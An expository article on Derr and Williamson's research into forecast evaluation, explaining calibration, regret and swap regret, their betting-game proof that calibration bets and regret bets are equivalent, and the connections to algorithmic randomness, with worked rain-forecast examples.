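# Rabanus Derr and Robert C. Williamson on what makes a forecast good

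## Calibration and regret before 2024

A probabilistic forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. A single outcome can hardly prove such a forecast wrong, since both a wet day and a dry one are compatible with 40 per cent. Judging a forecaster therefore requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes, and a rule for comparing them. Statisticians, meteorologists and machine-learning researchers have mostly relied on two such rules. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 40 per cent of the days with a 40 per cent forecast, and likewise for other values. A forecaster has low regret if the total penalty for their misses is not much higher than some rival's.

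Rabanus Derr and Robert C. Williamson, both of the University of Tübingen and the Tübingen AI Center, study how these two rules relate. *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (2024) argues that calibration and regret have essentially equal power to discredit a forecast. They revised that paper under a new title in 2025. A later paper with Jessie Finocchiaro, *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2026), examines what calibration offers people who rely on forecasts. The word "felicity" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose theory of speech acts deals with utterances that do something, such as promising. Felicity conditions describe how well such an act meets its aims. Derr and Williamson apply the same idea to predictions, which might be meant to inform somebody or to guide a decision. A felicity condition is then a standard for whether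 a prediction has served its purpose. They concede that Austin's notion is broader than the tests they study.

### Loss, calibration score and regret

Let $P_t$ be the forecast probability of rain on day $t$, for $t = 1, \dots, n$, and let $y_t$ be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it does not. A loss $\ell(y_t, P_t)$ measures how bad the forecast was, given the outcome. The standard example is the squared error $(y_t - P_t)^2$, whose average over the $n$ days is called the Brier score. Squared error is a "proper" loss, meaning that a forecaster who believes that rain has probability $p$ minimizes their expected loss by announcing $p$.

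Derr and Williamson define the calibration score on a chosen group $S$ of days as the gap between the average outcome and the average forecast:

$$C(S) = \left| \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} y_t - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} P_t \right|.$$

Any group will do. In ordinary usage the groups consist of days with the same forecast, or nearly the same. Regret needs an expert instead of a group. If the expert forecasts $E_t$ on day $t$, the forecaster's regret is

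$$R(E) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(y_t, P_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(y_t, E_t).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.4 chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on six of them. The average outcome is 0.6, so the calibration score is 0.2. Each rainy day adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the squared loss and each dry day adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$, for a total of $6 \times 0.36 + 4 \times 0.16 = 2.8$. An expert who always says 0.6 has a total loss of $6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36 = 2.4$. The regret against that expert is 0.4, which equals ten times the square of the calibration score.

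### The quarrel

In that example both standards reveal the same fault, but it is easy to construct one where they disagree. Suppose it rains on five of ten days. Forecaster A gives a 0.5 probability of rain every day, while Forecaster B gives 0.9 on each rainy day and 0.1 on each dry one. A's calibration error is zero and his total squared loss is 2.5. B's forecasts are off by 0.1 in each of his two groups, but his total squared loss is only 0.1. A is better calibrated, but B has a much lower loss and is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

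Much of the dispute over this kind of case goes back to *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) by the statistician A. P. Dawid. Dawid considered a coherent weather forecaster, one whose probabilities all come from a single distribution over everything he might observe, updated daily as new information arrives. Someone picks a test set of days, and the only restriction is that they must decide whether to include each day before seeing its weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster is certain, under his own distribution, that his average forecast on the test set and the frequency of rain there will converge as the set grows without end. If the set contains all days with a forecast near 30 per cent, for example, he is certain that it will rain on about 30 per cent of them in the long run, and so that his forecasts are calibrated.

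Dawid found this awkward. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster assigns probability zero to being miscalibrated and cannot correct himself after a bad record without becoming incoherent. Dawid advised correcting anyway. He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities like the output of a statistical system, which he would modify or drop on clear evidence of miscalibration. Calibration thus gave Dawid an external check that coherence could not provide. He did not think it sufficient, pointing out that forecaster A, who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day, also passes.

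Dawid (1985) went further in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, arguing that any two sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes must agree in the long run if both meet his calibration criterion. He argued that the values they agree on can count as objective probabilities for those outcomes, relative to the information the forecasters used.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the 1982 article, asked what finite run of days should convince anyone that a forecaster is miscalibrated, since no finite run constrains the limit. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence, a possibility Dawid had doubted but not ruled out. Oakes made the real chance of rain depend on the forecast and differ from it, for instance 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, so that it rains on about 80 per cent of the days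 with a forecast of 0.3. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), Mark Schervish showed in the same year that no algorithm can guarantee calibration in the classical sense. These results concern guarantees against the worst possible weather, so calibration can still be used to test an existing record.

Teddy Seidenfeld's objection, also from 1985, is more fundamental because it concerns the test itself. If every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, long-run calibration is no reason to trust one of them over another. In the short run, a calibration score rewards hedging. If Forecaster B knows that half the days will be wet, he can eliminate his calibration error by announcing 0.5 every day. His squared loss would rise from 0.1 to 2.5, and the public would no longer learn which days he thought were likely to be wet. A proper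 loss gives him no incentive to do this. Derr and Williamson list Seidenfeld and Schervish among those who argued for regret over calibration. They put Dawid's 1985 paper in the same list, so the two sides were never sharply divided.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, gave the complaint an exact form. They regard forecasting as two jobs. The forecaster sorts days into bins, one bin for each forecast value, and then puts a label on each bin, namely the value itself. The Brier score $\mathcal{B}$ splits accordingly:

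$$\mathcal{B} = \mathcal{R} + \mathcal{K}.$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the average squared gap between a bin's label and the frequency of rain in that bin, and $\mathcal{R}$, the refinement score, is the average variance of the weather inside the bins. Forecaster A has $\mathcal{K} = 0$, and $\mathcal{R} = 0.25$ because half the days in his one bin are wet and half are dry. Forecaster B has $\mathcal{K} = 0.01$ because his labels are slightly off, and $\mathcal{R} = 0$ because each of his bins contains only wet days or only dry days.

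On this view, expertise lies in how the forecaster sorts the days. Changing the labels does not affect $\mathcal{R}$. $\mathcal{K}$ does not measure how well the forecaster tells one day from another, and a forecaster can drive it to zero without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. If each day's rain is like the toss of a fair coin, $\mathcal{R}$ stays close to 0.25 for everybody, so a Brier score of 0.25 is not evidence of a poor forecaster unless we know how predictable the weather was. One way to deal with this is to compare a forecaster's loss with that of an expert who faced the same weather.

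A miscalibrated expert can become calibrated without giving up his expertise. Foster and Hart propose replacing each of his forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when he made that same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score $\mathcal{K}$, whatever the weather.

### Where the two standards met

The split of the Brier score also explains the coincidence in the ten-day example. Take the days on which a forecaster said $p$, let there be $n_p$ of them, and let $r_p$ be the fraction on which it rained. Their total squared loss is

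$$n_p\, r_p(1 - r_p) + n_p\,(p - r_p)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the label $p$. The second vanishes if the forecaster replaces $p$ with $r_p$, so it is exactly what he could have saved by relabelling. Added up over all forecast values, that saving is his swap regret under squared loss. For a general loss, swap regret compares the forecaster with the best relabelled version of himself:

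$$\text{swap regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(y_t, P_t) - \min_{\varphi} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(y_t, \varphi(P_t)),$$

where $\varphi$ ranges over all rules that replace each forecast value, wherever it occurs, with some other value. With squared loss, swap regret is simply $n$ times $\mathcal{K}$. The forecaster who said 0.4 on ten days has a swap regret of 0.4. Forecaster A has none and forecaster B has 0.1.

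So one kind of regret ranks A above B, just as calibration does. Part of the old disagreement was about which rival to use when measuring regret. A has no regret compared with a relabelled copy of his own forecasts, but he has a regret of 2.4 compared with B.

Derr and Williamson trace this link to Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, who in 1983 related a squared calibration score to regret under the quadratic loss. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved it again in 1998, without referring to them, and used it to construct a calibrated forecaster. The forecaster chooses forecasts partly at random in a way that keeps swap regret under squared loss small, which makes them calibrated with high probability. The randomness avoids the negative results of 1985 because an adversary choosing the outcomes can no longer foresee the exact forecast and contradict it.

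Dawid's 1985 paper gives another link between calibration and regret, based on testing calibration on many sets of days. If rain falls on every odd day and on no even day, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated over all days together but not over the odd days, a test set anyone could have picked in advance. Dawid showed that a computable forecast that stays calibrated on all computable test sets does at least as well, under a proper loss and over an infinite horizon, as any other computable forecast. The theorem holds only in the limit and gives no bound for a finite record.

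Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, judged forecasts by how well they serve the people who use them. Their decision maker treats each forecast as the true probability and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. His regret is the payoff he would have had by acting on the overall frequency of rain every day, minus the payoff he actually got. Each decision maker corresponds to a proper loss, so a forecaster who does not know who will use the forecasts has to do well under all of these losses at once.

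A forecast with lower squared loss can still earn less for people who bet on it. In their counterexample, scaled here to 100 days, it rains on half the days. The forecaster always says 1 or 0, and he is right on 80 per cent of the wet days and 80 per cent of the dry ones. His squared loss is 20, while a rival who always says 0.5 has a loss of 25. Each day a listener can bet on rain, winning 0.9 or losing 0.1, or on dry weather, winning 0.1 or losing 0.9. Rain is the better bet whenever its probability is above 0.1, so the rival's followers bet on rain every day and earn 40. The forecaster's followers bet on rain when he says 1 and on dry weather when he says 0, and they earn 30. They earn less because of the number he gives on the days he says 0. It rains on one in five of those days, and if he had said 0.2, his followers would have bet on rain and also earned 40.

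Calibration does protect them. Kleinberg and colleagues measure it by adding up, over all forecast values $p$, the difference between the number of rainy days that the forecast implies and the number that occurred:

$$\text{Cal} = \sum_{p} |p\,n_p - m_p|,$$

where $m_p$ counts the rainy days among the $n_p$ days with forecast $p$. For every decision maker whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, regret is at most four times this number. If the calibration error becomes negligible relative to the number of days, so does everybody's regret.

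Calibration is sufficient for low regret across all decision makers, but not necessary. If half the days are rainy, a constant forecast of 0.5 has zero calibration error. Suppose each forecast is then moved towards the true outcome by a different amount, never more than 0.001. Each group of days with the same forecast now contains only one day, and the calibration error jumps to roughly half the number of days. Yet every forecast has moved closer to the outcome, and nobody who follows the forecasts is noticeably worse off.

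Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration error, the largest regret under any bounded proper loss. It is easier to keep small than calibration error. Over $T$ days, a randomised forecaster can keep the expected U-calibration error to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. No forecaster can guarantee a calibration error that grows more slowly than about $T^{0.528}$, and the method of Foster and Vohra achieves $T^{2/3}$.

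Other papers from 2023 tied swap regret to multicalibration, a fairness requirement that forecasts be calibrated on many overlapping groups of people. By then, researchers had linked calibration and regret too often for coincidence to be plausible. But each link depended on specific conditions, whether squared loss, an infinite horizon, a rival who always forecasts the overall frequency, or one way of adding up the scores of different groups. Nobody had a general account of why tests based on average gaps between forecasts and outcomes and tests based on losses kept rejecting the same bad forecasts, or of whether they would still do so when a forecaster announces something other than a probability, such as the median of tomorrow's temperature.

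## The 2024 betting game that links calibration and regret

Derr and Williamson treat every test of a forecast as a bet against it. A forecaster who announces a 40 per cent chance of rain implies that certain bets about rain are bad for whoever takes them. If someone makes money by taking only those bets, the forecast is in doubt. Calibration and regret are two ways of choosing the bets.

### One round of the game

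The players are a forecaster, a gambler and nature, which stands for whatever produces the outcomes. In each round nature reveals a hint, such as this morning's air pressure, and the forecaster announces a forecast. The gambler sees both and picks a gamble $g$, which pays him $g(y)$ if the outcome is $y$; a negative payment is a loss. Nature then reveals the outcome. The gambler's capital is the sum of his payments over all rounds, and the forecaster wants to keep it low. The rounds need not follow one another in time; each could be one of a thousand patients whom a model assesses at once. Derr and Williamson assume nothing about nature, so the outcomes may come from a fixed distribution, from an adversary, or from people who react to the forecasts.

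With a free choice of gambles, the gambler could pick one that pays 1 in any weather. He would get rich and show nothing. He may therefore play only available gambles, those that do not gain on average by the forecaster's own probabilities. For a forecast probability $P$ of rain, with rain again coded as 1 and a dry day as 0, this means

$$(1-P)\,g(0) + P\,g(1) \le 0.$$

At $P = 0.4$, the gambler may take a gamble that wins 1 on a rainy day and loses 1 on a dry day, because the forecaster expects it to lose 0.2, but he may not take the reverse gamble, which the forecaster expects to gain 0.2. The gambler must also choose his gamble before he sees the outcome, because otherwise he could bet on rain on exactly the days when it rained.

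In their 2025 revision, *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, Derr and Williamson support this rule by showing that a gambler who obeys it cannot profit against a forecaster with perfect foresight. They also claim that any gambler who fails to profit against such a forecaster must be obeying the rule. That does not follow, since a gambler could break the rule by taking a guaranteed gain of 1 on Monday and still lose overall by accepting a guaranteed loss of 2 on Tuesday.

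Betting at the forecaster's odds is an older idea. In *Defensive forecasting*, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues (2005) described a sceptic who chooses a stake $s$ each day and receives $s(y - p)$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. He starts with a capital of 1, may never risk going into debt, and refutes the forecasts by multiplying his capital many times. Derr and Williamson let their gambler choose any available gamble, whatever its form, and their general game doesn't forbid debt.

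That freedom makes a win harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the forecast was 0.4 on each of ten days and it rained on six. A gambler who receives $y - 0.4$ each day ends up with 2.0. The forecaster expected him not to make a gain, so this counts against the forecast. But even if the chance of rain really were 0.4 each day, independently of the other days, he would still win 2.0 or more about one time in six. He could also have won 20 by raising his stakes tenfold. Under the no-debt rule, the size of a win is easier to interpret because, if the forecasts are right, the chance of turning 1 into 20 is at most one in twenty.

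A gambler's failure to win does not prove that the forecast is good, because he may have chosen his bets badly. In Dawid's example, it rains only on odd days. A gambler who bets on rain every day against the constant forecast breaks even, while one who bets only on the odd days wins every time.

### Forecasts of a mean or a median

Forecasters often announce less than a full distribution. A weather service may give the expected rainfall, or the median temperature. Derr and Williamson call such a summary a property, written $\Gamma$, and translate a forecast $\gamma$ of it into a set of distributions, namely all those for which the property has the value $\gamma$. A gamble $g$ is then available if it does not gain on average under any distribution in the set:

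$$\sup_{\phi\,:\,\Gamma(\phi) = \gamma} \mathbb{E}_\phi[g(Y)] \le 0.$$

Suppose rainfall can only be 0, 10 or 20 millimetres and the service forecasts a mean of 10. The set of distributions with that mean includes the one in which 10 is certain and the one in which 0 and 20 are equally likely. The gambler may not take a gamble that wins 1 at 0 or 20 and loses 1 at 10, because its expected gain is positive under the second distribution. The service forecast only the mean, so the gambler may not test it on the spread.

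Two kinds of function connect a property with observed outcomes $y$. An identification function $\nu(y, \gamma)$ averages to zero exactly when $\gamma$ is the true value of the property. For the mean, it is $y - \gamma$. A consistent loss $\ell(y, \gamma)$ has its lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true value. The squared error $(y - \gamma)^2$ is consistent for the mean, and the absolute error $|y - \gamma|$ is consistent for the median. The probability of rain is the mean of an outcome coded as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so the earlier examples are all forecasts of means.

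The derivative of the squared loss $(y-\gamma)^2$ with respect to $\gamma$ is $-2(y - \gamma)$, which is the mean's identification function multiplied by −2. Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth, in *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023), describe this as the general pattern for convex, differentiable losses. Derr and Williamson credit them with connecting identification functions to calibration. To check the calibration of a median forecast, one averages the median's identification function instead of the $y - \gamma$ used for a mean.

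Some summaries, such as variance, have neither an identification function nor a consistent loss. Rainfall that is certain to be 0 has a variance of zero, and so does rainfall that is certain to be 20, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 100. If variance had an identification function, the function's average would be zero in both certain cases and therefore in the mixture too, so the mixture's variance would have to be zero. A similar argument rules out a consistent loss.

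### The three results

A gambler has no reason to play a gamble if another available one pays at least as much whatever happens. Theorem 24 of the 2024 paper tells him which ones to consider. If the property has an identification function and the forecast is $\gamma$, then for every available gamble $g$ there is a number $\alpha$, positive or negative, such that

$$g(y) \le \alpha\,\nu(y, \gamma) \quad \text{for every outcome } y,$$

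or else $g$ is a limit of gambles with this property. The gambles on the right-hand side are calibration bets. In the rainfall example, a gamble that pays −3, −1 and 2 for 0, 10 and 20 millimetres is available. The calibration bet $0.2\,(y - 10)$ pays −2, 0 and 2, so the gambler should prefer it. When there are only finitely many outcomes, as here, the clause about limits is unnecessary.

The name fits because the gambler's capital measures calibration. When the forecast is of the mean and he stakes 1 on each case in some group and 0 on all others, his capital is the sum of $y_t - P_t$ over the group. Apart from its sign, this sum is the group's size times its calibration score. If the sum is negative, he stakes −1 instead of 1. Each gambler tests a single group, so calibration in the ordinary sense requires one gambler for every forecast value.

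Theorem 28 is the counterpart for regret. If the property has a consistent loss that meets a convexity condition, then every available gamble satisfies

$$g(y) \le \beta\,\bigl(\ell(y, \gamma) - \ell(y, c)\bigr) \quad \text{for every outcome } y,$$

for some weight $\beta \ge 0$ and some rival forecast $c$, or is a limit of gambles that do. These are regret bets. Over many rounds they add up to the forecaster's regret against an expert who announces the values $c$, with a weight on each round.

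The condition is that the loss has a convex superprediction set, which means that for any weighted average of experts' losses, some single forecast does at least as well whatever the outcome. For example, if two experts give rain probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, their average squared error is 0.17 if it rains and 0.37 if it stays dry. A single forecast of 0.6 does better either way, with errors of 0.16 and 0.36. Derr and Williamson regard this as a weak requirement, since one can usually replace a loss that fails it with an equivalent one that meets it.

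Corollary 29 combines the two theorems. If a property has both an identification function and a suitable consistent loss, then the gambles that calibration bets can match or beat, together with their limits, are exactly the available gambles. The same is true of regret bets. A gambler who plays only calibration bets or only regret bets therefore gives up nothing that matters.

The proofs compare the distributions under which each kind of bet is unprofitable. If no calibration bet gains on average under a distribution, whether its stake is positive or negative, then the average of $\nu$ is zero and the distribution has the announced value of the property. If no regret bet gains on average, then no rival forecast has a lower expected loss, so the distribution again has the announced value. Both kinds of bet are therefore unprofitable under the same distributions. A duality theorem from convex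 analysis completes the proofs, because under the conditions that Derr and Williamson verify, a closed, convex collection of gambles is fully determined by the distributions under which none of them gains on average. This step needs the convexity condition on the loss, because the sum of two regret bets has to be no better than some single regret bet.

### The picture for a 40 per cent forecast

With only two outcomes, each gamble is a point in the plane. Its horizontal coordinate is its payment on a dry day, $g(0)$, and its vertical coordinate is its payment on a rainy day, $g(1)$. For $P = 0.4$, the available gambles satisfy $0.6\,g(0) + 0.4\,g(1) \le 0$, so they fill the half-plane on and below a straight line through the origin. The calibration bets $\alpha(y - 0.4)$ make up the line itself. At a stake of $\alpha = 1$, the bet on rain is the point $(-0.4, 0.6)$.

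Moving any available gamble below the line up and to the right until it meets the line improves it. The gamble that wins 1 on a rainy day and loses 1 on a dry one is the point (−1, 1). The forecaster expects it to lose 0.2, so adding 0.2 to both payments puts it on the line at (−0.8, 1.2), which is a calibration bet with a stake of 2. This argument is essentially all of Theorem 24 for two outcomes.

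Regret bets stay below the line. Under squared error, the bet against an expert who says $q$ pays

$$(y - P)^2 - (y - q)^2 = (q - P)(2y - P - q).$$

As $q$ varies, these points trace a curve that touches the line only at the origin, where the expert agrees with the forecaster and the bet pays nothing. Weights stretch the curve outwards. For an expert above the forecaster, the weight $\frac{1}{2(q - P)}$ gives

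$$\frac{(y - P)^2 - (y - q)^2}{2(q - P)} = y - \frac{P + q}{2}.$$

As $q$ falls towards $P$, this approaches the calibration bet $y - P$ but never equals it. The left-hand side is the difference between two losses divided by the distance between two forecasts, so its limit is the derivative of a loss, which is where the identification function came from. On the ten days, six of them rainy, the bets have the following results.

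| Bet | Weight | Rainy day | Dry day | Gain over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, $q = 0.6$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Regret, $q = 0.5$ | 5 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 1.5 |
| Regret, $q = 0.41$ | 50 | 0.595 | −0.405 | 1.95 |
| Calibration | none | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2.0 |

Under the forecaster's probabilities, the regret bettor loses $(q - P)/2$ a day on average, while the calibration bettor breaks even. This accounts for the whole difference in the last column. Philippe Casgrain, Martin Larsson and Johanna Ziegel found a similar ranking in *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022), which builds betting tests for a fixed claim about a property. Derr and Williamson note that the tests in that paper based on identification functions are more powerful than those based on losses.

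Without the weights, the forecaster's regret over the ten days is 0.4 against the expert who says 0.6, but only 0.039 against the one who says 0.41. Ordinary regret is largest against the expert closest to the truth, whereas the approximation needs an expert who barely disagrees with the forecaster and a weight of 50 to scale up the small regret. Derr and Williamson know of no existing evaluation measure that uses regret with arbitrary weights. Their equivalence therefore covers regret as people usually compute it only as a special case, where the gambler gives up some of his options.

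### Training a model on average loss

A machine-learning model usually learns by minimising its average loss on a set of examples, each consisting of an input $x_t$ and a known outcome $y_t$. In the game the inputs are the hints, the model is the forecaster, and all rounds run in parallel. The gambler plays regret bets against the ideal expert, who announces the true probability $\eta(x)$ of the outcome given the input. His average capital is

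$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(\ell(y_t, P(x_t)) - \ell(y_t, \eta(x_t))\bigr).$$

Training does not require the unknown $\eta$, because the expert's loss does not depend on the model. Any reduction in the model's average loss therefore reduces the gambler's capital by the same amount. A different gambler could stake 1 on the cases where the model predicts $p$ and 0 elsewhere, which gives the usual check of calibration.

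Both gamblers test the model's claim about the probability of the outcome, but they may win very different amounts. Forecaster B from the earlier example was always off by 0.1, so B's squared error is only 0.01 a day worse than that of an expert who was certain and right each time. A gambler who bets on rain whenever B says 0.9 wins 0.1 each time.

### How far the equivalence reaches

Derr and Williamson acknowledge that their result is qualitative. One cannot use it to work out the size of a forecaster's regret from a calibration score of, say, 0.2. Some of the older results did give such numbers, but only for particular losses or kinds of regret, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) matches the regret of a decision maker with a given utility to a calibration score. The corollary, though only qualitative, covers many more properties and losses.

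It also does not provide a general method for turning a group on which a forecaster is miscalibrated into an expert who outperforms him, or the reverse, though the formula above does so for squared error. To imitate a calibration bet on rain for some group of days, one can choose an expert who gives a slightly higher probability than the forecaster on those days, and give the expert's advantage a large weight on those days and zero weight on all others. But an expert who says 0.41 whenever the forecaster says 0.40 is just a way to express a calibration test in terms of losses. He has no view of his own about the weather, and finding him does not help anyone find a better forecaster.

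The game also leaves out some kinds of test. Each payment depends on one forecast and one outcome, and the gambler combines the payments. His stakes may depend on earlier days, so he can exploit a pattern such as rain after every dry spell. But he cannot ask what the forecast would have been if yesterday had been dry, or inspect the program that produced the forecasts. Computer scientists have studied both of these kinds of test, and the corollary does not apply to either.

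### Forecasters who name many distributions

The general game lets the forecaster announce any set of distributions, so he can protect himself by being vague. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) sets out which bets are allowed when the forecaster gives an interval of probabilities. If he forecasts a 30 to 50 per cent chance of rain, the gambler can bet on rain only at a price of 0.5 or more, and against it only at a price of 0.3 or less. Over the ten days, six of them rainy, betting on rain at 0.5 every day wins 1.0 in total, half of what the gambler won by betting on rain against the exact forecast of 0.4. If the forecaster widens his interval to 20 to 60 per cent, the gambler pays 0.6 a day for the same bet and breaks even.

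At the extreme, the forecaster declares every distribution possible. A gamble is then available only if it has no positive payment, because for each outcome, some distribution makes it certain. The forecaster can never lose, but he also gives the public no information.

Property forecasts limit this escape. For a yes-or-no event, the mean fixes the probability. With more outcomes, a forecast of the mean is still consistent with many distributions, as in the rainfall example, but the forecaster has no control over how many. He chooses the value, and the question he has to answer determines which distributions have that value. A property with the same value for every distribution would let him be as vague as before, so whoever sets the question has to ask for something informative.

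Derr and Williamson do not solve the problem for forecasters who choose their own sets. The restriction to available gambles rules out unfair tests of such a forecast, but it does not penalize vagueness. A good penalty would have to discourage empty forecasts without pushing a forecaster who is honestly unsure into false precision. Derr and Williamson also leave open which bets are best when the forecaster announces several properties at once, such as a mean and a variance.

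## Good forecasts and random outcomes

When a gambler wins heavily against a forecaster, we naturally conclude that the forecasts were bad, but we could equally well conclude that the outcomes were not random, because they followed a pattern that the forecasts missed. Both conclusions rest on the same record of forecasts, outcomes and winnings. Derr and Williamson therefore treat "the forecasts fit the outcomes" and "the outcomes are random with respect to the forecasts" as two descriptions of one relation. They do not claim to have discovered this, but they had not seen the argument spelled out elsewhere.

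"Random" here describes a record of outcomes. Statisticians more often apply the word to a source, such as a fair coin, which can produce any sequence. In 1919, the mathematician Richard von Mises first tried to define which individual sequences are random.

### Why the gambler needs limits

Von Mises wanted to base probability on long sequences of repeated events. He called an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s a collective if the share of 1s approaches a limit, and if it approaches the same limit in every subsequence picked out by a selection rule, such as "every third day" or "every day after two dry ones". He called the second condition the law of the excluded gambling strategy, because a gambler who bets at fixed odds gains nothing by choosing which days to bet on.

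The condition is useless without some limit on the rules. For any sequence of wet and dry days, some list contains exactly the wet ones, even if nobody could have written it in advance, and the share of rain on that list is 100 per cent. Only trivial sequences, such as endless rain, meet the condition under every possible rule. The same problem arises with gamblers. Some fixed plan of bets happens to be right every day, and requiring gamblers to bet before seeing the outcome does not exclude it.

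Alonzo Church proposed in 1940 to admit only selection rules that a computer program could carry out. There are far fewer programs than sequences, so many sequences pass the test under all of these rules. Jean Ville had exposed a second weakness of selection rules in 1939. For any set of selection rules, a gambler who varies his stakes can detect everything the rules detect, and some such gambler can also detect something they miss.

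As Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen recount, the theory of computation revived the subject in the 1960s. Per Martin-Löf started from a probability distribution over infinite sequences, such as the one for a fair coin. Every sequence has probability zero under this distribution, so low probability cannot separate random sequences from the rest. Martin-Löf instead used tests, which are programs that check for a regularity and assign each sequence a level. The probability of reaching level $m$ must be at most $2^{-m}$. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if no test assigns it arbitrarily high levels.

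One such test counts how many entries at the start of a sequence follow the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A fair coin follows it for at least $m$ tosses with probability $2^{-m}$. The sequence that alternates forever follows the pattern for every $m$, so it is not random for a fair coin. Later work showed that the Martin-Löf random sequences are also those that no program can substantially compress, and those on which no computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount of money.

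### Randomness as a limit on winnings

Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, based a definition on the gambler. It uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, so it needs no distribution over whole sequences. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and may never borrow. If $V(s)$ is his capital after a history $s$ and the next forecast is $p$, then

$$(1-p)\,V(s,p,0) + p\,V(s,p,1) \le V(s).$$

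Derr and Williamson prove that this is the same as playing only available gambles.

Vovk and Shen combine all the permitted strategies into one universal gambler. They number the strategies and divide the initial capital among them, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. If any one strategy makes unlimited money, so does the universal gambler. The outcomes are random with respect to the forecasts if the universal gambler's capital always stays below some fixed ceiling. A strategy is permitted if a program can approximate its capital from below, even if there is no way to tell how close the approximation is. The numbering is possible because this condition is slightly weaker than computability.

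Persistent miscalibration rules out randomness in this sense. Suppose it rains on six days in every ten and the forecast is always 0.4. A gambler who bets on rain with a stake of half his current capital multiplies that capital by 1.3 on a wet day and by 0.8 on a dry one, so he nearly doubles his money every ten days.

Proposition 35 of the 2024 paper makes the link to calibration general. Whatever available gambles a gambler plays, there are stakes $\alpha_t$ such that his capital $K_n$ after $n$ rounds satisfies

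$$K_n - K_0 \le \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,(y_t - P_t).$$

The right-hand side is a calibration bettor's winnings, and the bound follows from applying Theorem 24 to each day's gamble. Derr and Williamson call the result non-constructive, but with two outcomes the stake is $g(1) - g(0)$, the gamble's payment for rain minus its payment for a dry day.

The bound applies to the universal gambler, so if the matching calibration bettor's winnings stay bounded, the universal gambler's capital does too, and the outcomes are random. The converse is less secure, because the calibration bettor may win more than the universal gambler, in which case a limit on the universal gambler's capital doesn't limit the calibration bettor's winnings. Derr and Williamson advise caution about the converse. They argue informally that the universal gambler's bets are probably only slightly worse than calibration bets.

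Derr and Williamson explain their caution by saying that a mixture of calibration bettors need not be a calibration bettor. With two outcomes, however, it always is, because mixing them just averages their stakes. The real obstacle is that a program approximating capital only from below cannot in general compute the difference $g(1) - g(0)$, so the matching calibration bettor may not be a permitted gambler. Part of the converse holds. If the outcomes are random, every permitted calibration bettor who never borrows has bounded winnings, because the universal gambler's portfolio includes him.

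In von Mises's older definition of randomness, each gambler stakes 1 on selected days and 0 on the others, and the outcomes are random if each gambler's average winnings tend to zero. This condition is exactly the same as long-run calibration on each group of selected days. Dawid's criterion of calibration on all computable test sets extends the idea to forecasts that change from day to day, and Vovk and Shen credit him with the first definition of randomness for such forecasts.

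### Randomness as a limit on regret

The second definition compares the forecaster's loss with, roughly, the smallest loss that a computable predictor could achieve. This benchmark, called predictive complexity, goes back to Vladimir Vovk and Chris Watkins in 1998. In *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (2015), Vovk describes it as the loss of an ideal strategy with infinite computing time.

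The formal definition uses running totals $L_n$ that start at zero. After every history, there must be a forecast $E$ for which the total rises by at least $\ell(y, E)$, whichever outcome $y$ occurs. Predictive complexity is the smallest such total, up to a constant, that a program can approximate from above. It exists for losses that satisfy a condition called mixability, including the squared error and the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln P$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-P)$ if it does not. The outcomes are random in this second sense if the forecaster's total loss never exceeds predictive complexity by more than some fixed amount.

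Proposition 40 ties that excess to regret. For any running total of this kind, computable or not, there is an expert with forecasts $E_t$ such that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(y_t, P_t) - L_n \le \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(\ell(y_t, P_t) - \ell(y_t, E_t)\bigr).$$

The proof adds up the increases in $L_n$. Derr and Williamson interpret the expert behind predictive complexity as "the best, computable" one. This description is loose, because a program may be able to approximate the benchmark but not compute the expert's forecasts.

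According to Corollary 39, the two definitions agree under logarithmic loss if the forecasts come from a computable forecasting system with values strictly between 0 and 1. A forecasting system gives a forecast for every possible history, including those that never happened, so it determines a probability distribution over infinite sequences. The corollary combines two earlier results. Vovk and Shen had shown that under these conditions their definition coincides with Martin-Löf's, and Vovk and Watkins had shown the same for the definition based on predictive complexity. Derr and Williamson also take the universal gambler and predictive complexity from this literature, but they are the ones who connect both to the calibration and regret bets of their game.

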